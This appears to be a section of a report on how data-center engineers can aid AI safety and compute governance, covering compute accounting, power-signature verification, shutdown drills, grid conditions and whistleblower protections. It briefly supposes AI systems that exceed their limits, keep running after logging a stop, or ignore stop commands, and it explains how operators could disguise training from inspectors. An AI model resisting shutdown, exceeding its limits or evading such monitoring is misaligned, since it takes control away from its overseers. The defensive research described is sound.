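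The case for public machines is stronger for research that involves training models. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* had 6.9 billion weights and learned from roughly 500 billion tokens. Training each one would take about 14,000 GPU hours at the efficiency assumed earlier for a large training run. That is more than the 10,000 available through Isambard-AI's entry-level route, and the researchers needed several models. They lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starting points, so they don't know how much their results would vary by chance.

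Public evaluators also need computing power that doesn't belong to the companies they are testing. A developer that hosts a test can see the questions and could train its next model to answer them. The UK government gave independence and the need for a trusted environment as reasons for the AI Security Institute's guaranteed capacity.

Owning a supercomputer doesn't give an evaluator the weights of a leading commercial model, though. The institute can modify and retrain models whose developers publish the weights, but for others it depends on the access the company allows. It also couldn't build a substitute quickly, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half.

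The government plans to expand Britain's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. If it published how many computing hours the institute uses each year, and for what, outsiders could judge how much of that expansion goes to safety research.

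## What infrastructure engineers can do for AI safety

Much of what AI safety needs from the people who run data centers is close to their ordinary work. For example, they already have the meters and job logs they need to publish an honest count of computing hours, and doing so takes no knowledge of alignment.

| Task | Skills | Practicable now? | Who must agree | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
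| Measuring and reporting compute | Metering, job scheduling | Yes, from bills, meters and logs | Operator, or a regulator if reporting is compulsory | What the computing was for |
| Verifying claims about workloads | Signal analysis, networking, hardware security | Partly, in small tests and by inspection | Operator, and both governments under a treaty | Whether a permitted model is safe |
| Securing facilities | Physical, network and firmware security | Yes, against most attackers | Operator and developer | Whether a model will misuse access it is allowed |
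| Preparing and rehearsing shutdown | Electrical operations, cluster software | Yes, during planned maintenance | Operator, developer and tenants | How a system that resisted would behave |
| Investigating incidents | Forensics, fault analysis | Yes, if the records survive | The companies involved | Why the model acted as it did |
| Writing standards | Design and testing experience | Yes, but it takes years | Standards body, and often the engineer's employer | Whether anyone follows them |
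| Advising governments | Broad technical knowledge, plain writing | Yes | The agency, and often the engineer's employer | How much risk the public should accept |

Many data center operators deliberately cut a site's grid supply from time to time to check that the batteries and generators take over. The staff who run these tests could also rehearse a shutdown, checking that a particular cluster stops on command and doesn't restart. A drill would turn up wrong phone numbers, missing keys and unlabeled breakers, but it presumably wouldn't show whether the shutdown would work if the model resisted it.

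After an outage, engineers work out what happened from alarms, logs and the order in which breakers opened. They could do the same after an AI system exceeds its limits, using some records that the system couldn't easily alter. If a software log shows that a model stopped at 2:10 but its rack drew full power until 2:40, something kept running for half an hour. Companies may not have to tell anyone about such a discovery. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), published by Reuters in September, discusses that question. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it doesn't require the owners of data centers they rent to do so.

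### Checking what a data center is doing

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed how governments could do this for AI, assuming that the likely violators were other well-funded governments. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of the review states that building powerful AI under current conditions will most likely kill everyone on Earth. The methods would work just as well for a milder agreement.

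Scher and Thiergart considered three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that the model in a safety test is the one the developer actually uses. Attestation could help with the third by showing that the weights are the same in both places. The second is the hardest for engineers, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic.

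One answer is "compute accounting", which applies the reasoning behind flexHEG's receipts to an ordinary log of what every chip did. After inspectors check the log, the unexplained chip-hours should be too few for a forbidden training run. The earlier 45-megawatt cluster of 32,000 chips has 69 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. If inspectors accept the operator's account of 66 million, the other 3 million would be enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Whether a training run of that size is forbidden depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals, four of which set a fixed ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

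Inspectors could check the log by re-running a random sample of its entries and comparing the results. If 5% of the entries were false and a re-run always exposed a false one, 60 re-runs would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. But the operator would have to hand over code and weights that a government might guard as closely as the location of its missiles. Scher and Thiergart would do the re-runs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also relies on one, but it would have to be built first. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so an accurate log contains more arithmetic than the model needed, and an operator could try to pass off other work as these repeated calculations.

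Network engineers could avoid the secrecy problem by limiting the connections between chips. A chatbot's answers contain far less data than chips exchange during training, so inspectors could require an operator to wire its chips in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still serve a text model but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, plus inspections and cameras. The slow links would hamper services that handle images or video, and they would be a less effective limit if developers learned to train with much less communication.

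Giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells someone inside the data center where to point the camera. In-person inspections take a lot of labor, as Ansari notes, and can't be continuous.

### Measuring electricity from outside the chip

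In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished the three kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, probably because memory speed limits that step.

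In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a variation that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. An inspector with temporary access records the chip's supply current during permitted work, and afterward investigates anything that doesn't resemble the recordings. The check caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed into permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weakness is its reliance on the original recordings. If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity, they notice because the alarm goes off almost constantly. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the check may later accept training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore want someone present during the recording who knows the machine well enough to tell what it is doing.

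A meter on the site's main supply would be easier to install and guard than probes on 32,000 chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter taking at least two readings a second. From five minutes of data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of periods without one. At that rate, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so they also combined readings over many hours. When they simulated operators who disguised the rhythm, most disguises failed, and the most effective ones made training much less efficient.

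All of that evidence is simulated, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. A data center engineer could help immediately by persuading their employer to release some. Real measurements would also show how often other causes produce a similar rhythm, as a large batch of documents or a badly tuned controller might.

Electricity is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the type of number, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose an operator declares work that could plausibly use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. The inspector has to accept a reading of 100, so if the work used only 80, the operator could use the other 20 for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) quantifies this gap for Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, energy readings alone couldn't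 exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do simpler arithmetic faster.) With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

### Sites nobody has declared

Inspectors can only meter sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping new chips within monitored sites, making sure those sites follow the rules, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search to fail first, as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

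Their reasoning depends largely on cooling equipment. A data center of about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every site above that size in its test and missed the four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for a 1-megawatt data center resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A 100-kilowatt data center fits in a 12-meter container.

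Sales records can help trace many advanced AI chips, but not all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million such chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million, about 30 times as many as the 45-megawatt cluster uses.

Their last resort for a monitored site is to switch it off, which they consider reliable because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. Backup power complicates this, so this part of the plan would benefit from a data center designer's advice.

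### What the records of a 45-megawatt site reveal

Suppose an inspector has 90 days of power, cooling and network records from the 45-megawatt cluster, but no access to its code.

Even a perfectly accurate electricity reading can't show whether the developer exceeded the old US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the total also depends on how close to peak speed the chips ran. The meter shows that the site used 97 million kilowatt-hours, which is consistent with about 32,000 chips of the H100's generation. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would have performed 10²⁶ operations. At 20% they would have performed half as many, and at 50% a quarter more.

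Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so an inspector can check the electricity meter against the cooling records. Removing 45 megawatts of heat takes about 1,070 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. If the meter recorded 45 megawatts but the cooling plant was removing 60, the inspector should ask where the other 15 came from, and might find gas turbines behind the building. Cooling responds too slowly to reveal changes in power use that last only seconds.

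Ordinary power readings, taken every 15 minutes or so, show when the work started and stopped and whether it rose and fell with users' daily activity. A chatbot is usually busier in the afternoon than at four in the morning, while training continues all night. A long batch of inference also continues all night, and a faster meter would help to distinguish it from training. Under Kimpson and colleagues' assumptions, one training run filling the site would make its power dip by roughly 9 megawatts about once a second.

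Network records would show a constant stream of small requests and answers if the site was serving the public. If it was training a model by itself, they would probably show long quiet periods and an occasional large transfer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that crosses the site's outside connection, which would make it hard for the operator to change its account of that traffic later. According to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers could add the necessary taps to existing data centers and could also place them between machines inside.

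From all this, the inspector could conclude with some confidence that around 32,000 chips were heavily used between two dates, probably for one large training run. The records wouldn't show which model was being trained, what its developer wanted it for or whether it was aligned.

Filling those gaps takes other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent sources. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sources that rely on people could be ready soonest. For the technical ones, the paper lists unfinished engineering work, including suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small clusters that rival governments could guard together.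 Engineers could start on any of these before there is a treaty.

### Using the grid connection

A 45-megawatt site can't normally get power from the grid without a connection agreement, and some people in AI safety want to attach conditions to that agreement. The applicant would have to disclose whether it planned to train frontier models, who its main customers were and how it would stop a system in an emergency. An AI safety agency would judge the answers, since utilities have no expertise in models. Sites that cooperated might get connected sooner.

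Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a special rate for businesses that use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency mining and similar work. The utility can make these customers cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer who obtained a connection for another purpose and turns out to be mining may face extra costs. These rules are meant to manage electricity supply, but they show that a utility can set terms based on what a customer's computers are used for.

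Operators' answers about AI would be harder to check. An operator can switch the same chips from serving a model to training one without the utility noticing, or describe the whole site as ordinary cloud computing. Companies could avoid conditions on grid connections by generating their own power or building in another country. Regulators whose legal job is to keep power reliable and affordable would probably also need a new law before they could impose AI safety conditions. Power engineers could draft sensible questions and find out which loads an operator can interrupt safely, but even complete answers would cover only large sites that depend on the grid.

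### Recruiting engineers

80,000 Hours thinks hardware expertise could be the most valuable thing some people have to offer, but warns that the career won't suit most people. It mainly wants people who already know about chip design, hardware security, cryptography or semiconductor manufacturing to move into research and policy, at organizations such as RAND and CNAS. Those who stay in industry can still answer researchers' questions. 80,000 Hours says the field may need many more experts or only a few.

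High Impact Engineers, which encourages people in physical engineering to work on major global problems, has a much shorter guide, Fellows's *AI Safety and Governance*. It suggests studying chip supply chains, doing technical safety research or protecting infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and refers readers to 80,000 Hours for more on hardware. Neither guide offers much to someone who runs a cooling plant and wants to help without changing jobs, though rehearsing a shutdown or releasing power data would require such a person.

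80,000 Hours acknowledges that hardware work could speed up AI progress by making chips better or cheaper, and that a well-paid industry job can be hard to leave. It recommends treating such jobs mainly as a way to gain skills and contacts. It also suggests saving more than usual, or giving away income above a set amount, so that a later pay cut is bearable.

That reply works well for an engineer who already has the skills and can move now. It is weaker for a student who would first spend five years making Nvidia's chips faster. But one engineer among tens of thousands probably does little to speed up AI, and could make a large difference in a field as small as compute governance. The objection also applies to some safety work. Baker and colleagues point out that good verification could let American companies sell chips in countries where export controls now prevent it.

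The best-documented career moves have been from policy to laboratory work. Kulp worked on policy at RAND before making the H200 recordings at Intelligence Security Laboratories. Mauricio Baker led the RAND paper on verification and was in Oxford's engineering department by the time he worked on the power studies. Most of their co-authors came through AI safety fellowships and training programs. Kimpson also works in the University of Melbourne's school of mathematics and statistics, and he and his colleagues took their method for following the one-second rhythm from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy.

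The engineering firm Amodo Design has also contributed, through a service that hosts GPUs fitted with instruments for security research. These include the H200 that Kimpson measured, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings, including 680 recordings of attempts to disguise training, so a signal-processing engineer can try to improve on their results without buying a chip.

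### What the professional codes ask

Most engineers who worry about AI will stay in their jobs, and some will come to doubt their own projects. IEEE's code of ethics commits members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Under ACM's 2018 code, members should report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The code also states that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so members should assess a risk carefully before reporting it.

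Suppose an electrical engineer is preparing the power supply for a new hall, and a tenant's employee mentions that the model to be used there ignored stop commands in testing. Both codes tell members to work within their competence, which suggests reporting what the engineer can vouch for. If nobody has ever tested the hall's emergency shutdown, that might endanger the public, and the engineer can report it in writing and refuse to certify the system until someone tests it. The remark about the model is hearsay, and the engineer knows almost nothing about the model, so can't judge how serious the problem is. The engineer can still reasonably pass the remark on to the people responsible and ask who has looked into it.

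Confidentiality makes it harder for engineers to report concerns outside their organization. Under ACM's code, members should keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, the organization's rules or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities, which supports going to a regulator much more clearly than going to a journalist.

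The codes are least helpful to an engineer who thinks AI development as a whole is too dangerous. They deal with hazards that an engineer can identify, and leave this decision to individual conscience. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Read literally, the codes might require an engineer who believed that figure to stop building AI data centers, since no engineer would approve a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse. However, a bridge engineer can calculate the risk and strengthen the bridge, while the 5% is an opinion about the future of a technology, and no change to a data center's wiring would alter it much.

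They can't protect anyone's job either. In 1972 BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, fired three engineers who had taken their doubts about its automatic train control to a member of its board. Later that year a faulty component made a train speed up as it approached a station, and it ran off the end of the track. IEEE supported the engineers in court, arguing that their duty to the public was part of their employment, but the engineers settled before a judge could rule on that argument. Unlike a data center engineer with doubts about a tenant's model, they had also worked on the system they were criticizing.

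### Protection for whistleblowers in 2026

Baker and colleagues want whistleblowers because a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. If 50 people knew about a forbidden training run, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. With five people, the chance would be about 10%, so whistleblowing is less reliable at small sites, which satellites also miss. In reality the chances aren't independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, and the law affects how many are willing to speak.

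Ordinary US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. An engineer at a colocation firm would be unlikely to attract such coverage.

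SB 53 goes further than ordinary law by protecting some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not cover a developer's own cooling engineer or anyone who works for the developer's landlord.

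In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a broader federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would forbid employers to punish people for reporting security weaknesses or AI violations. As introduced, it covers contractors, and its definition of a violation includes failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging lawmakers to strengthen the pending proposals.

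*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes stationing outside auditors full-time in organizations likely to do restricted research. An engineer could then also mention a worry to someone on site who has the access and training to follow it up, although the auditors would need to cover the data centers as well as the research offices.

For now, an engineer in New York can report unsafe or illegal AI practices to the state attorney general. In September 2026 the office invited AI workers, and anyone else with information, to submit reports through a secure website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Reports can be anonymous, but anonymity may not help much in a data center with a small night shift, where only two or three people could have seen a particular breaker log.
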